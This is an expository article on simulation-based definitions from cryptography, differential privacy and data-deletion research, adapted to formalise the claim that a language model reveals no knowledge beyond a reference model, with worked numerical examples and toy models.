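# Simulation-based definitions of a model revealing nothing beyond a reference model

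## Semantic security, zero knowledge and the idea of a simulator

Developers sometimes want to claim that a language model lacks certain knowledge or a certain capability, such as how to make a nerve agent or the text of a novel that was in the training data by mistake. A simulation-based definition turns this claim into a comparison with a second model, the reference model, which never had the knowledge. An adversary is any procedure that tries to extract the knowledge within stated limits on time and queries. The tested model reveals nothing beyond the reference model if another procedure, called the simulator, can match whatever an adversary gets from the tested model while using only the reference model.

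Cryptographers worked out this style of definition in the 1980s, for encryption and then for proofs.

### Why a list of secrets is not enough

A definition of "the ciphertext reveals nothing" can't simply list everything an eavesdropper must not find out, as Goldwasser and Micali (1984) explained in *Probabilistic Encryption*. Public-key encryption at the time relied on trapdoor functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret key. This only prevents an eavesdropper from recovering the whole message, so they may still learn part of it. For example, suppose a fixed number g is raised to a secret power x, and the result is divided by a suitable large prime. Recovering x from the remainder is hard, as far as anyone knows, but a quick test shows whether x is odd or even.

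Worse, no deterministic encryption can hide every fact about a message. Whether the message's ciphertext is an even number is itself such a fact, and anyone who sees the ciphertext can check it. Adding that fact to the list does not help, because there is always another like it. Goldwasser and Micali solved this by making encryption random, so that each message has many possible ciphertexts.

Another difficulty is that an eavesdropper may already know something about the message. Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, gives the example of an eavesdropper who knows that the message is in English. No encryption scheme could meet a definition that forbids the attacker to know anything about the message. Cryptographers therefore compare an attacker who sees the ciphertext with one who sees nothing, and call the scheme secure if the first does no better than the second. Knowing that the message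 is in English doesn't count against the scheme, because both attackers know it.

### Semantic security

Goldwasser and Micali defined semantic security using guessing games. Let f be any function of the message, such as its first letter, whether it contains the word "attack", or the whole message. In the blind game, the adversary knows only how likely each message is, so its best strategy is always to guess the most likely value of f. In a game that is harder for the scheme, the adversary chooses f and also sees the ciphertext. The scheme is semantically secure if no efficient adversary wins this game noticeably more often than a blind guesser would. For example, if 90% of messages say "yes", a blind guesser can guess the message correctly 90% of the time, and an efficient adversary who sees the ciphertext should not do noticeably better.

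There is no explicit simulator in the 1984 definition. The later form, which Lindell uses, has one in all but name. For every efficient adversary A there must be an efficient A′ that never sees the ciphertext, such that for every f and h

Pr[A(ciphertext, length, h) = f(message)] < Pr[A′(length, h) = f(message)] + a negligible amount.

Here h is the auxiliary input, which is whatever the adversary has learned about the message from other sources. Both A and A′ receive it. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. A quantity is "negligible" if, for every positive constant c, it is smaller than 1/nᶜ once n is large enough, where n is a security parameter that sets things like key length. A works in the real experiment and A′ in the ideal experiment, where security holds trivially because there is no ciphertext to learn from. A′ does get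 the length of the message, so the definition allows encryption to reveal length.

The one-time pad is the clearest example. Sender and receiver share a key, a random string of bits as long as the message, and the sender flips each message bit where the key has a 1. The keys 00, 01, 10 and 11 turn the message 10 into 10, 11, 00 and 01, so each of the four possible ciphertexts has probability 1/4. The message 11 produces the same four ciphertexts with the same probabilities. In general, an eavesdropper sees uniformly random bits whatever the message is.

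We can use this to build A′. It tosses a coin for each bit of the message, gives the result to A as if it were a ciphertext, and repeats A's answer. A's input has exactly the same distribution in both experiments, so A′ is right exactly as often as A. A′ is called a "simulator" because it runs A in a fake environment, which doesn't require knowing how A works or what A is trying to learn. The drawback of the one-time pad is that the key must be as long as the message and can be used for only one message.

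### Perfect, statistical and computational indistinguishability

With shorter keys the fake environment cannot be perfect, so we have to decide how good it must be. To measure this, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, use an imaginary judge who receives a sample from one of two distributions and answers 0 or 1. The distinguishing advantage is the difference between the judge's probabilities of answering 1 on samples from the two distributions. If it is zero, the judge's answer gives no information about which distribution the sample came from. If it is 0.1 and a fair coin toss picks the distribution, the judge can name the right one 55% of the time.

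Perfect indistinguishability means that the two distributions are equal, so every judge has an advantage of zero. Statistical indistinguishability allows some advantage, but it must be negligible even for a judge with unlimited computing time, as long as the judge sees only polynomially many samples. For example, suppose one source produces all n-bit strings with equal probability, and the other does the same except that it never produces the string of all zeros and produces the string of all ones twice as often. For n = 20, the best judge with one sample has an advantage of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million.

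Computational indistinguishability also limits the judge's time. The standard example is encryptions of 0 and of 1 under a secure public-key scheme. A judge with unlimited time could find the secret key and decrypt, so the two distributions are statistically as far apart as they can be. An efficient judge, however, can do only negligibly better than guessing. Most practical cryptography relies on this version, which depends on the assumption that some problem is hard.

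Encryption with short keys also has a simulator. The simulator A′ generates a key, encrypts a string of zeros as long as the message (Lindell calls this "garbage") and runs the adversary A on the result instead of on an encryption of the real message. If this change noticeably affected A's success rate, A could be used to distinguish encryptions of the message from encryptions of zeros. So if no efficient test can distinguish the encryptions of any two messages, A′ must do about as well as A, and the scheme is semantically secure. Goldwasser and Micali proved this implication and called indistinguishability of encryptions "polynomial security".

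The converse, that semantic security implies indistinguishability, has a shorter proof. Suppose an efficient test has an advantage of 0.1 at telling encryptions of "buy" from encryptions of "sell". Let the message be either one with equal probability, and let f indicate which it is. A guess made without the ciphertext is right half the time and the test is right 55% of the time, so semantic security fails. The two notions are therefore equivalent. This is useful because semantic security expresses what people want from encryption, while indistinguishability is usually what they can prove.

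### A zero-knowledge proof and its simulator

In a zero-knowledge proof, one party, the prover, convinces another, the verifier, that a statement is true, and the verifier learns nothing else. The adversary here is the verifier. Unlike an eavesdropper, who only listens, the verifier takes part in the conversation, which is closer to the position of somebody prompting a model.

A small protocol from Goldwasser and colleagues concerns squares. Take remainders after division by a number x, and consider only numbers that share no factor with x. A number y is a square modulo x if some number multiplied by itself leaves the remainder y. For x = 35, the number 11 is a square, because 9 × 9 = 81 = 2 × 35 + 11. When x is very long and its prime factors are secret, nobody knows a fast way to tell in general whether y is a square. The prover wants to show that it is, without giving away a root. Each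 round goes like this:

1. The prover picks a random square u and sends it.
2. The verifier tosses a coin and sends the result.
3. On heads, the prover sends a random square root of u. On tails, the prover sends a random square root of u × y.
4. The verifier squares the answer and checks it.

If y is not a square, then u and u × y cannot both be squares, so a lying prover fails each round with probability at least one half. The chance of passing twenty rounds is below one in a million.

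The simulator has no root of y, so it works backwards. It guesses the coin toss and picks the answer w, then computes a u that fits. If the guess is heads, u is w². If the guess is tails, u is w² divided by y. With x = 35, y = 11, a guess of tails and w = 3, u is 9 divided by 11 modulo 35, which is 4, since 4 × 11 = 44 = 35 + 9. The record of the round, "4, tails, 3", passes the verifier's check, although the simulator never used the fact that 9 is a root of 11. The simulator shows u to the verifier's program. If the program's coin disagrees with the guess, the simulator discards the round and tries again, so a round takes two attempts on average. The surviving records have exactly the same distribution as real ones.

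The proof is convincing even though anyone can fake the record, because a real prover has to commit to u before the coin toss, while the simulator can redo any round that went badly.

The definition requires a simulator for every efficient verifier, including those that deviate from the protocol. Goldwasser and colleagues show why with a simple protocol for the opposite claim, that y is not a square. The verifier sends numbers constructed so that, if the claim is true, it already knows which are squares, and the prover identifies the squares. A verifier that follows the protocol therefore learns nothing new from the answers. But a verifier that sends 42 instead learns whether 42 is a square, which it may have had no quick way to compute. *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge* (Vadhan, 2007) describes a protocol about graphs with the same weakness. Cryptographers use the term honest-verifier zero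 knowledge for the weaker guarantee, which covers only verifiers that follow the protocol. Tests with only such verifiers would have missed the weakness in both protocols.

The verifier and the simulator also get the same auxiliary input, which may include the history of earlier conversations. Without this input, Goldwasser and colleagues could not prove that a zero-knowledge protocol stays zero-knowledge when repeated. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that every statement with an efficiently checkable proof also has a zero-knowledge proof, provided that secure encryption exists.

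### Measuring how far apart two distributions are

It is reasonable to require negligible differences of an encryption scheme, but two separately trained language models will differ by much more, so we need to specify how much difference to allow. P denotes the output distribution in the real experiment, and Q denotes the output distribution in the ideal one.

Randomised response, an old survey technique, is an example with two outcomes. People asked an embarrassing yes-or-no question answer truthfully with probability 3/4 and lie with probability 1/4. Someone whose true answer is yes therefore says yes with probability 3/4 (distribution P), and someone whose true answer is no says yes with probability 1/4 (distribution Q).

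Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)| = ½ (½ + ½) = 0.5.

It equals the largest advantage that any judge can have with a single sample, whatever the computing power.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, over outputs drawn from P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log₂(P(y)/Q(y)) = ¾ log₂ 3 + ¼ log₂ ⅓ ≈ 0.79 bits.

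*An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues, 2025) calls the log ratio the "privacy loss" from seeing one particular output, so KL divergence is the mean privacy loss.

Maximum KL divergence takes the worst output in place of the average one:

KLmax(P‖Q) = max log₂(P(y)/Q(y)) = log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) uses both KL measures to compare models. A maximum KL divergence of k bits means that no event is more than 2ᵏ times as probable under P as under Q. In the survey, the maximum is about 1.58 bits, because a yes is three times as likely from one person as from the other and 2¹·⁵⁸ ≈ 3.

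Differential privacy comes from the study of databases. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, consider a randomised procedure that publishes something about a database, and they compare its output distributions on two databases that differ in one person's record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of outputs,

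P(S) ≤ e^ε Q(S) + δ,

and likewise with P and Q exchanged. Randomised response satisfies this with ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and δ = 0. Allowing δ = 0.25 brings ε down to ln 2 ≈ 0.69, because ¾ = 2 × ¼ + ¼. With ε = 0 the smallest possible δ is 0.5, the total variation distance. And when δ = 0, the smallest ε is just the larger of the two maximum KL divergences, P from Q and Q from P, in natural logarithms instead of bits.

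Sarwate and colleagues interpret the definition as a limit on how accurately any test can detect whether the person answered yes. The test's error rates must satisfy e^ε × (false alarm rate) + (miss rate) ≥ 1 − δ, and the inequality must also hold with the two rates swapped. At ε = ln 3 and δ = 0, a test with a 5% false alarm rate misses at least 85% of true yeses.

The choice of measure matters most for rare outputs. Suppose a reference model prints a certain secret once in 10,000 answers and the tested model prints it once in 100.

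| Measure | Survey answer | Rare secret |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.5 | 0.0099 |
| KL divergence | 0.79 bits | 0.05 bits |
| Maximum KL divergence | 1.58 bits | 6.64 bits |
| Smallest ε when δ = 0 | 1.10 | 4.61 |
| Smallest δ when ε = ln 2 | 0.25 | 0.0098 |

By total variation or KL divergence the two models look almost the same. Yet somebody who asks the tested model a hundred times will probably see the secret, and the other two measures pick up the hundredfold increase. (A small δ can hide it again, as the last row shows.)

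Dwork and colleagues rejected total variation distance for this reason. Their example is a procedure that publishes each record in full with a small probability. If that probability is one in a thousand, adding or removing one person shifts the output distribution by only 0.001 in total variation, but in a database of 10,000 people about ten lose their privacy completely. They call this a "lottery" philosophy and find it unpalatable.

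They also explain why ε cannot be negligible, although a cryptographer would like it to be. Changing records one at a time can turn any database into any other. If each change had almost no effect on the output, all of them together would have almost none either, and the published statistics would be useless. Useful statistics therefore have to leak some information, and the losses add up, so two releases that each guarantee ε together guarantee only 2ε.

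Differential privacy can also be described with a simulator. In an appendix, Dwork and colleagues let the simulator run the same procedure on the database with the person's record deleted, and they require the result to be within ε of the real output. Every ε-differentially private procedure meets this requirement. Any procedure that meets it is 2ε-differentially private, because two databases that differ only in one person's record become identical when that record is deleted, and the real output on each is within ε of the output on that shared database. A reference model that never had the target knowledge plays much the same role as the database with the record deleted.

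### What a language model is, for these purposes

For every prompt x, a language model gives each possible output y a probability p(y|x). It writes the output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole output is the product of each token's probability given the prompt and the tokens before it. If the first token has probability 1/2 and the second, given the first, has probability 1/5, the pair has probability 1/10. All the measures above therefore apply to two models that receive the same prompt, and the models can be close on one prompt but far apart on another.

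The probabilities depend on the model's weights, often billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, which produces a base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as helpful conversations. Developers often follow it with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Unlearning changes the weights again, aiming to remove either a whole capability or the influence of particular documents. The obvious standard of comparison for forgetting documents is a control model, retrained from scratch without them. For a large model, this means repeating the entire training run, so there is interest in methods that use less computation.

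An adversary's capabilities depend on its access to the model. People who use a model through a website have black-box access, meaning they can send prompts and read the outputs. Anyone who downloads the weights has white-box access and can inspect the network, fine-tune it, or run it as often as their hardware allows. Vyas and colleagues point out that a network could hold its entire training set in its weights and still never produce an output that resembles a protected work. Comparing outputs would not detect this, but someone with the weights might be able to recover the whole training set.

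## The definition for a language model, part by part

Let M be the tested model and R the reference model. A is an adversary that can use M, S is a simulator that can use R, and z is the auxiliary input, which A and S both receive. M reveals nothing beyond R if, for every A within a fixed budget, there is an S within a similar budget such that, for every z and every test D,

|Pr[D(z, Aᴹ(z)) = 1] − Pr[D(z, Sᴿ(z)) = 1]| ≤ δ.

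Here Aᴹ(z) is A's output after it reads z and sends M as many prompts as the budget allows. D is a judge that reads this output and returns 0 or 1, and δ is the largest distinguishing advantage the definition permits. For example, D might return 1 if the output is a workable recipe for a nerve agent. If A gets such a recipe from M 12% of the time and δ is 0.01, some simulator must get one from R between 11% and 13% of the time.

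No paper seems to give a full definition for hazardous capabilities, so the one here combines parts of the definitions for encryption, zero-knowledge proofs and differential privacy. Each published definition for language models lacks something. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) requires that, for every prompt, the probability of a response that reveals a given item of knowledge stays below a small ε. This definition has no reference model, so a model breaks the limit by repeating a fact that the user typed in, even though the user learns nothing.

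Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure leakage against what the adversary believed beforehand. If the adversary assigned probability p to the right answer before the conversation and p′ afterwards, the leakage is p′ log(p′/p). A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 counts as 2.85 bits, but a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 counts as only 0.03, although both are ninefold increases. The baseline is the adversary alone, so anything it learns from M counts as leakage, even if it would have learned the same thing from a model without the target knowledge.

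*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring "harmful capability uplift", the advantage that a determined user gets from a model over search engines, open documents and ordinary software. This compares a real experiment with an ideal one, but for particular users and tasks rather than for every adversary. One of the paper's criticisms of existing company evaluations is that they lack control conditions, so nobody ran the ideal experiment.

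### The adversary and its access

A budget limits the number of prompts, the computing time and the tools, for example to 10,000 prompts and a week on one graphics card. Cryptographers usually let budgets grow with a security parameter, but a finished language model has only one size, so the budget and δ must be fixed numbers.

A can do anything within the budget, such as choosing each prompt based on earlier answers, repeating a question, or combining many answers into one result. Glukhov and colleagues distinguish a "security adversary", who succeeds if the model produces an output from a forbidden set, from an "inferential adversary", who succeeds by learning something, whether or not any single output is forbidden. The definition covers both because D examines A's final output rather than M's individual answers.

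This also helps with rare outputs, such as the secret that M prints once in 100 answers and R once in 10,000. If an adversary asks M 100 times and hands in all the answers, they include the secret 63% of the time. A simulator that does the same with R gets it 1% of the time. The advantage is about 0.62, compared with 0.0099 for a single answer.

The superscript in Aᴹ means that A has black-box access to M. With white-box access, A receives M's weights instead. S's access to R also has to be chosen. If anybody can download R, S should have its weights, because a real attacker could fine-tune R without using M. If R has never left the developer's servers, giving S its weights would let M satisfy the definition while revealing things that nobody outside could otherwise get.

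### Auxiliary input

An adversary may hold information that is harmless alone but helps it extract knowledge from M. Suppose the target knowledge is the code 1011, and M prints the string 1101. On its own, this string gives no clue to the code, so an evaluation that used only the string would find nothing wrong. But an old public document contains the random string 0110, and flipping the bits of 1101 wherever the document has a 1 gives 1011. This is a one-time pad with the ciphertext in M and the key in z. An adversary with the document gets the code every time. The simulator has the document but not M's string, so it can only guess and is right one time in 16.

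S must be chosen before z and work for every z. Otherwise, each z could have its own simulator, with the result of combining that z and M already in its code. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) uses this order in a definition for data deletion, which requires that for every attacker there is a simulator that works for all side information and all datasets.

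### The test and δ

D may need to know the right answers. Suppose M reveals a random 20-bit code and the simulator makes one up. If D doesn't know the real code, it can't tell the two apart, so M would pass. Giving D the code lets it reject the made-up one unless the simulator happened to guess correctly, which has probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. Lindell gets the same effect with "non-uniform" tests, which are given a string of advice prepared in advance. For a language model, D could be a marking scheme, an expert, or a laboratory that tries out the recipe.

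S comes before both D and z. If D came first, a developer could use a different simulator for each exam question, and no single simulator would have to be convincing on the whole exam.

The same δ must also apply for every z. Lindell warns against letting each statement in zero knowledge have its own negligible error. The simulator could then output nothing while the security parameter n is below 2 to the power of the statement's length. For larger n, it could find the secret by brute force, because the search would take only polynomial time in n. Every statement with an efficiently checkable proof would then trivially satisfy the definition.

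How small δ should be depends on the harm and the number of attackers. If δ is 0.01, M gives at most one extra success per hundred attempts that each use the full budget. That may be acceptable for the text of a novel, but perhaps not for a pandemic pathogen if thousands of people try.

### The simulator's budget

With unlimited computing time, a simulator could rediscover the target knowledge without M. *Quantifying Knowledge Complexity* (Goldreich and Petrank, 1997) gives an example in which Alice sends Bob the prime factors of a large number that he already has. Bob gains no information, because the number determines its factors. But he couldn't have computed them himself, and he can now do other things he couldn't before, such as extracting square roots modulo the number. A simulator with unlimited time would factor the number itself, so Alice's message would count as revealing nothing.

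If Alice instead sends Bob a thousand random bits, he receives a lot of information in the technical sense but gains no knowledge, because he could have produced similar bits himself by tossing a coin a thousand times.

Dangerous chemistry is more like the factors, because much of it follows in principle from physics and published data. A simulator with enough computing time, or with a laboratory and ten years, might work out anything M can explain about it.

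The budget can also be too small. S usually works by running A and answering its prompts, so it needs at least as much time and as many prompts as A. Any budget beyond that weakens the definition. If S has ten times A's budget, M can satisfy the definition while saving an adversary nine tenths of the work.

Cryptographers sometimes allow far more than that. *Simulation in Quasi-polynomial Time* relaxes zero knowledge by giving the simulator more than polynomial time, because polynomial-time simulators had not been enough for advanced ways of combining protocols. For n = 1,024, a polynomial bound of n² steps is about a million, while a quasi-polynomial bound of n to the power log₂ n is about 10³⁰. The relaxed guarantee is useful only if finding the secret would take even longer than the simulator is allowed.

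The tools S can use matter as much as its running time. Suppose S can try 20-bit codes on a login page that never locks, at a thousand a second. There are 1,048,576 possible codes, so S finds the right one within 18 minutes, and M passes even though it prints the code. This is reasonable if adversaries can use the login page too, but if only S can, the result is meaningless. S should therefore have the same tools as A.

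### A simulator with the answer built in

As it stands, the definition has a serious flaw. Because M is a single finished model, a simulator's code can contain the target knowledge or a copy of M. This simulator ignores R, gives A the answers M would have given, and passes every test with δ = 0. Such a simulator exists for every M, assuming its running time fits the budget, so every model would count as revealing nothing beyond any reference model.

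Building the target knowledge into the simulator defeats the purpose of having one. According to *Simulation in Quasi-polynomial Time*, whatever a malicious verifier achieves with the prover, it could have achieved alone by running the simulator. But an adversary who lacks the target knowledge can't write a program that contains it.

When a claim is about one particular M, the simulator could have what M reveals built in. In encryption, A′ can't have the message built in because it has to work for every distribution of messages. The simulator in a zero-knowledge proof is similarly limited because it has to work for infinitely many statements.

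*Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2007) discusses a similar problem with hash functions, which turn texts of any length into strings of a fixed length, such as 160 bits. It should be infeasible to find a collision, meaning two texts with the same string. But there are more texts than strings, so collisions must exist, and so must a short, fast program that prints one. The claim that no efficient program finds a collision is therefore false, even if nobody knows how to write that program. Rogaway considers two ways to avoid this problem. One is to treat the function as a random choice from a large family, and the other is to give explicit constructions instead of statements that something exists. Both apply to language models, though imperfectly.

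The equivalent of a random choice is to fix S before anyone draws the secret. For example, testers could fix S and then plant a random 20-bit code in M's training data. S would guess the code in one try with probability 2⁻²⁰, or 2⁻¹⁰ (about one in a thousand) if z contains the first ten bits. A stricter version requires the same S to work for all 1,048,576 possible codes. The definition by Cohen and colleagues is of this kind, because they choose the simulator before the dataset.

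This repair suits planted codes better than chemistry, since the synthesis of a nerve agent isn't chosen at random. Rogaway objects similarly to treating SHA-1, a widely used hash function, as a random member of a family, because the US standards agency NIST never said it had picked SHA-1 that way. A random secret also makes the result an average over all the models that training could have produced, while the public uses only one of them.

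Rogaway prefers theorems that give an explicit procedure for turning any attack on a protocol into a collision. If nobody can find collisions, then nobody can break the protocol, even though a program that prints a collision exists mathematically.

Requiring an explicit simulator is not enough for language models. A developer who has M can easily write down a simulator that contains a copy of it, whereas there may be nobody who knows a hash collision to write down. So the definition also has to specify what S looks like. The simplest choice is S = A, which means running the same adversary on R instead of M. The developer then has no separate simulator in which to put a copy of M. Testers can also run this comparison by trying every attack they have on both models, although no finite set of attacks covers every A.

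But running the same adversary A on both models can be too strict a test. An attack that depends on a phrase that happens to get past M's refusals may fail on R even if R has the same knowledge, so M wrongly appears to reveal something beyond R. To correct for this, testers can put as much effort into tuning the attack to R as went into tuning it to M. They can also allow a short, public adapter between A and R, which anyone can read to check that it doesn't contain the target knowledge.

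### Counting the bits of a hint

Instead of banning built-in knowledge, we can count how much of it S needs. Goldreich and Petrank study this for conversations that are not quite zero-knowledge, and they compare several measures of "knowledge complexity":

- In the oracle measure, the simulator can put questions to a helper, and the knowledge is the number of bits that the helper sends.
- In the fraction measure, the simulator gets no help, but only part of its output has to look like the real thing. If that part has probability 2⁻ᵏ, the conversation conveys k bits.
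- In the hint measure, the simulator gets a string that does not depend on its coin tosses. The knowledge is the length of the shortest string that works.

For a random 20-bit code, all three measures give 20 bits, because the helper sends the code, a blind guess is right with probability 2⁻²⁰, and the hint is the code itself. Goldreich and Petrank prove that the fraction measure is always within a constant number of bits of one version of the oracle measure. They take this as a sign that both measures are sound.

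They object to the hint measure because it can be far larger than the conversation. In one protocol they construct, Alice sends a single bit, yet no hint of polynomial length is enough to simulate it. A language model with a thousand unrelated 20-bit codes has a milder form of the same problem. An adversary who can ask for only one code gets 20 bits. But the hint comes before z, and z may determine which code A asks for, so the hint must contain all 20,000 bits. Both measures are useful for a language model, because the oracle measure is how much one conversation can convey and the hint measure is how much M contains that R lacks.

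Calculating the number of bits from δ instead can understate how much a conversation reveals. An early version of the paper by Goldwasser and colleagues used a similar definition, in which a conversation conveyed k bits if a simulator could get within total variation distance 1 − 2⁻ᵏ of it. Goldreich and Petrank point out that somebody who gives away a complete solution half the time, and otherwise nothing, would then convey at most one bit, no more than somebody who only reveals whether a solution exists. The later version of the paper omits the definition.

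The number of bits revealed doesn't measure danger either. Four bits are enough to identify which of sixteen published synthesis routes works, while a thousand bits of football results are harmless.

### Simulation and indistinguishability on four toy models

The usual definitions of unlearning have no simulator. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes exact unlearning as producing the same distribution of models as retraining without the forgotten data, and approximate unlearning as coming within some ε and δ of that distribution. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) turns the comparison into a game. The adversary receives the unlearned model and a control model in random order and has to say which is which. Unlearning succeeds if no efficient adversary does noticeably better than chance. An advantage of this definition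 is that it has no simulator in which the answer could be hidden.

Indistinguishability is also the stronger property. Suppose nobody within the budget can distinguish M from R by more than δ. If D's answers to Aᴹ(z) and Aᴿ(z) differed by more than δ, then running A on an unknown model and giving the result to D would distinguish M from R by more than δ, which contradicts the assumption. So D's answers differ by at most δ, and M reveals nothing beyond R, with S = A.

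The converse is false. Consider four versions of M, all built from the same R:

| M | Indistinguishable from R? | Passes with S = A? | Passes with a public adapter, fixed before the secret? | Hint needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of R | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| R with every letter of its answers shifted | No | No | Yes | None |
| R plus a secret 20-bit code | No | No | No | 20 bits |
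| R plus good Finnish | No | Only if D covers just the target knowledge | Only if D covers just the target knowledge | Enough to supply the skill |

The exact copy is easy, since A produces the same results with either model.

The second model gives R's answers with every letter replaced by the next one in the alphabet, so "cat" becomes "dbu". It is easy to tell from R, but it contains no additional knowledge. The simulator runs A, sends A's prompts to R and shifts the letters of each answer before passing it on. A receives the same answers as it would from the model, so δ is zero. The model would fail the definition if the simulator had to be A itself (S = A), because an adversary that shifts the letters back would turn R's ordinary English into gibberish.

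Indistinguishability can fail for reasons that have even less to do with knowledge. Brimhall and colleagues prove that no deterministic unlearning method can pass the test in their game if training is random, as it is for neural networks. The adversary has the original model, so it can repeat the unlearning and check which of the two candidates matches the result. This works even if the unlearned model retains no trace of the forgotten data.

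A model with less knowledge than R is also distinguishable from R but passes under simulation. If M answers every chemistry question with "I don't know", the simulator gives A that reply and never queries R. With S = A, the model would fail, because a test can check whether the result is "I don't know". The definition is therefore asymmetric, since this M reveals nothing beyond R but R reveals something beyond M. Such claims can also be chained, and their δ values add. If each of ten successive versions of a model reveals nothing beyond the previous one with δ = 0.01, the last reveals nothing beyond the original with δ = 0.1, as long as each simulator fits within the adversary's budget for the next comparison.

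The third model fails the definition, as it should. An adversary who asks for the code always gets it, while a simulator written before the testers drew the code has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of guessing it. The advantage is therefore about 0.999999.

Suppose a judge who reads Finnish accepts 90% of M's translations and 30% of R's. The judge's advantage is 0.6, so M fails the definition, although nobody is worried about its ability to translate Finnish. Any model that is generally better than its reference fails for the same reason.

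One solution is to restrict D to the target knowledge, for example by having it mark only answers about nerve agents. M then passes if its Finnish doesn't help with those answers. But if z contains a Finnish paper on nerve agents, an adversary can have M translate it, while the simulator has only R's poor Finnish, so M fails even the restricted test. Whether this matters depends on how easily the adversary could have got a translation elsewhere.

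If so, the developer can add a leakage function, which gives the simulator something extra that M is then allowed to reveal. Here it would be a translation program, so the simulator could translate the paper and M would pass. Cohen and colleagues include such a function in one version of their definition and point out that it makes the leakage explicit, so that people can argue about it and try to reduce it. They also note that if the function leaks everything, every algorithm passes. A developer who allows all of M's "harmless" answers, including those on general chemistry, may have allowed most of what somebody needs to make a nerve agent.

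## Simulators and control models in the study of data deletion

A leakage function deliberately gives the simulator extra information, but every other input to the simulator has the same effect. A system can reveal any fact the simulator receives and still satisfy the definition. Two definitions with the same real experiment can therefore provide very different guarantees. Research on private databases and on deleting personal data has good examples, because several groups have pursued much the same goal with different simulators.

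Data deletion usually concerns one person, Alice, whose record is in a database or a training set. Laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let her demand its erasure. By then, the company that holds the record may have published statistics based on it or trained a model on it.

### A simulator with a sample of the data

In 1977 Dalenius proposed that a database should reveal nothing about a person that couldn't be learned without it. No useful database can meet this standard. If somebody knows that Alice is two inches shorter than the average American woman, a database that publishes the average height reveals hers, even if her record isn't in it. A simulator without the database couldn't work out her height.

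In *Towards Privacy for Social Networks*, Gehrke, Lui and Pass (2011) give the simulator s records drawn at random from the database after one person's record has been blanked. The adversary sees whatever the database publishes. The simulator's output must match the adversary's to within ε, measured as in differential privacy. They call this definition zero-knowledge privacy.

What the database may reveal depends on s. If s is zero, the database can't publish anything useful. If s is the size of the whole database, the simulator has everybody's record except Alice's, as in the simulator version of differential privacy. Differential privacy therefore lets a database reveal anything about Alice that follows from other people's records.

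A differentially private publication can still reveal a lot about a person. Gehrke and colleagues imagine a social network made up of groups of 200 friends, in which at least 80% of each group support the same party. The database publishes the share of Democrats in each group, with enough random noise for differential privacy at ε = 0.1. The noise is typically about 1/(200 × 0.1) = 0.05, far too little to hide the difference between 20% and 80%. Anyone who knows Alice's group can therefore guess her party correctly nearly 80% of the time. But a simulator given only a small random sample of s people would have no members from some groups, so it couldn't guess which party those groups support. The publication fails zero-knowledge privacy if the network is large and s is a small enough fraction of it.

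Stricter definitions reduce accuracy. For the average of a million numbers between 0 and 1, differential privacy at ε = 1 needs noise of about one millionth. A general method from Gehrke and colleagues needs noise of about 0.1 for s = 1,000. Drawing 1,000 records and publishing their average with a little noise usually works better, with a typical error below 0.02.

### Deleting a post that other people have read

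Suppose Alice writes on a public message board, Bob reads her post, and she later asks the board to delete it. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020) argue in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* that the world should then look as if she had never written it. Their definition has three parties: the data collector (the board), the deletion requester (Alice) and the environment (everyone else, including any attackers). In the real experiment, Alice sends data to the collector and must later ask for all of it to be deleted, while in the ideal experiment she stays silent.

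A judge then receives the collector's memory together with everything the environment saw. The collector is "deletion-compliant" if no judge can tell the two experiments apart with more than a negligible advantage. This definition doesn't need a separate simulator, because the ideal experiment is an ordinary run without Alice. It also forbids the collector from revealing anything, even that somebody deleted something, so a collector fails if its memory has a gap where a file used to be.

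The message board fails the definition because Bob saw the post, and any other collector that shows one user's data to another fails for the same reason. Garg and colleagues accept this, reasoning that a collector who passes data on can no longer ensure its deletion. They also suggest a less strict version, in which Alice sends the same kinds of messages in the ideal experiment but with different contents. The collector may then keep a record that it deleted something, but not of what it deleted.

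Garg and colleagues make one exception for the collector's benefit. Suppose the collector gives Alice a pseudonym, which it computes from her real name with a secret function. She opens a second account under the pseudonym and then deletes only the first. The collector could still work out her name from the second account, but it cannot know that the accounts are connected. Garg and colleagues rule out such cases by forbidding Alice to send messages to the environment. A developer who deletes a document from a training set has a similar problem if a paraphrase of it remains under another title.

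Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, argue that deletion and privacy should be separate requirements. Their simulator receives everything the environment saw in its dealings with the collector and has to reproduce the collector's memory after the deletion. The collector may therefore keep whatever other people have already seen.

Their example is a collector that gives each visitor a random string and reports whether the number of visitors on its list is odd or even. If Alice registers before Bob, he is told "even" instead of "odd". The collector fails the definition by Garg and colleagues because of this single bit. But once Alice has deleted her entry, the memory contains only Bob's string and the number 1. The simulator can compute both from what Bob saw, so the collector passes.

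Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, object that this is too permissive. A board that records who has read what could keep Alice's post forever once Bob has read it. A collector could even publish its entire memory, which would make simulation trivial. Godin and Lamontagne acknowledge such a loophole but set it aside because they assume collectors are honest.

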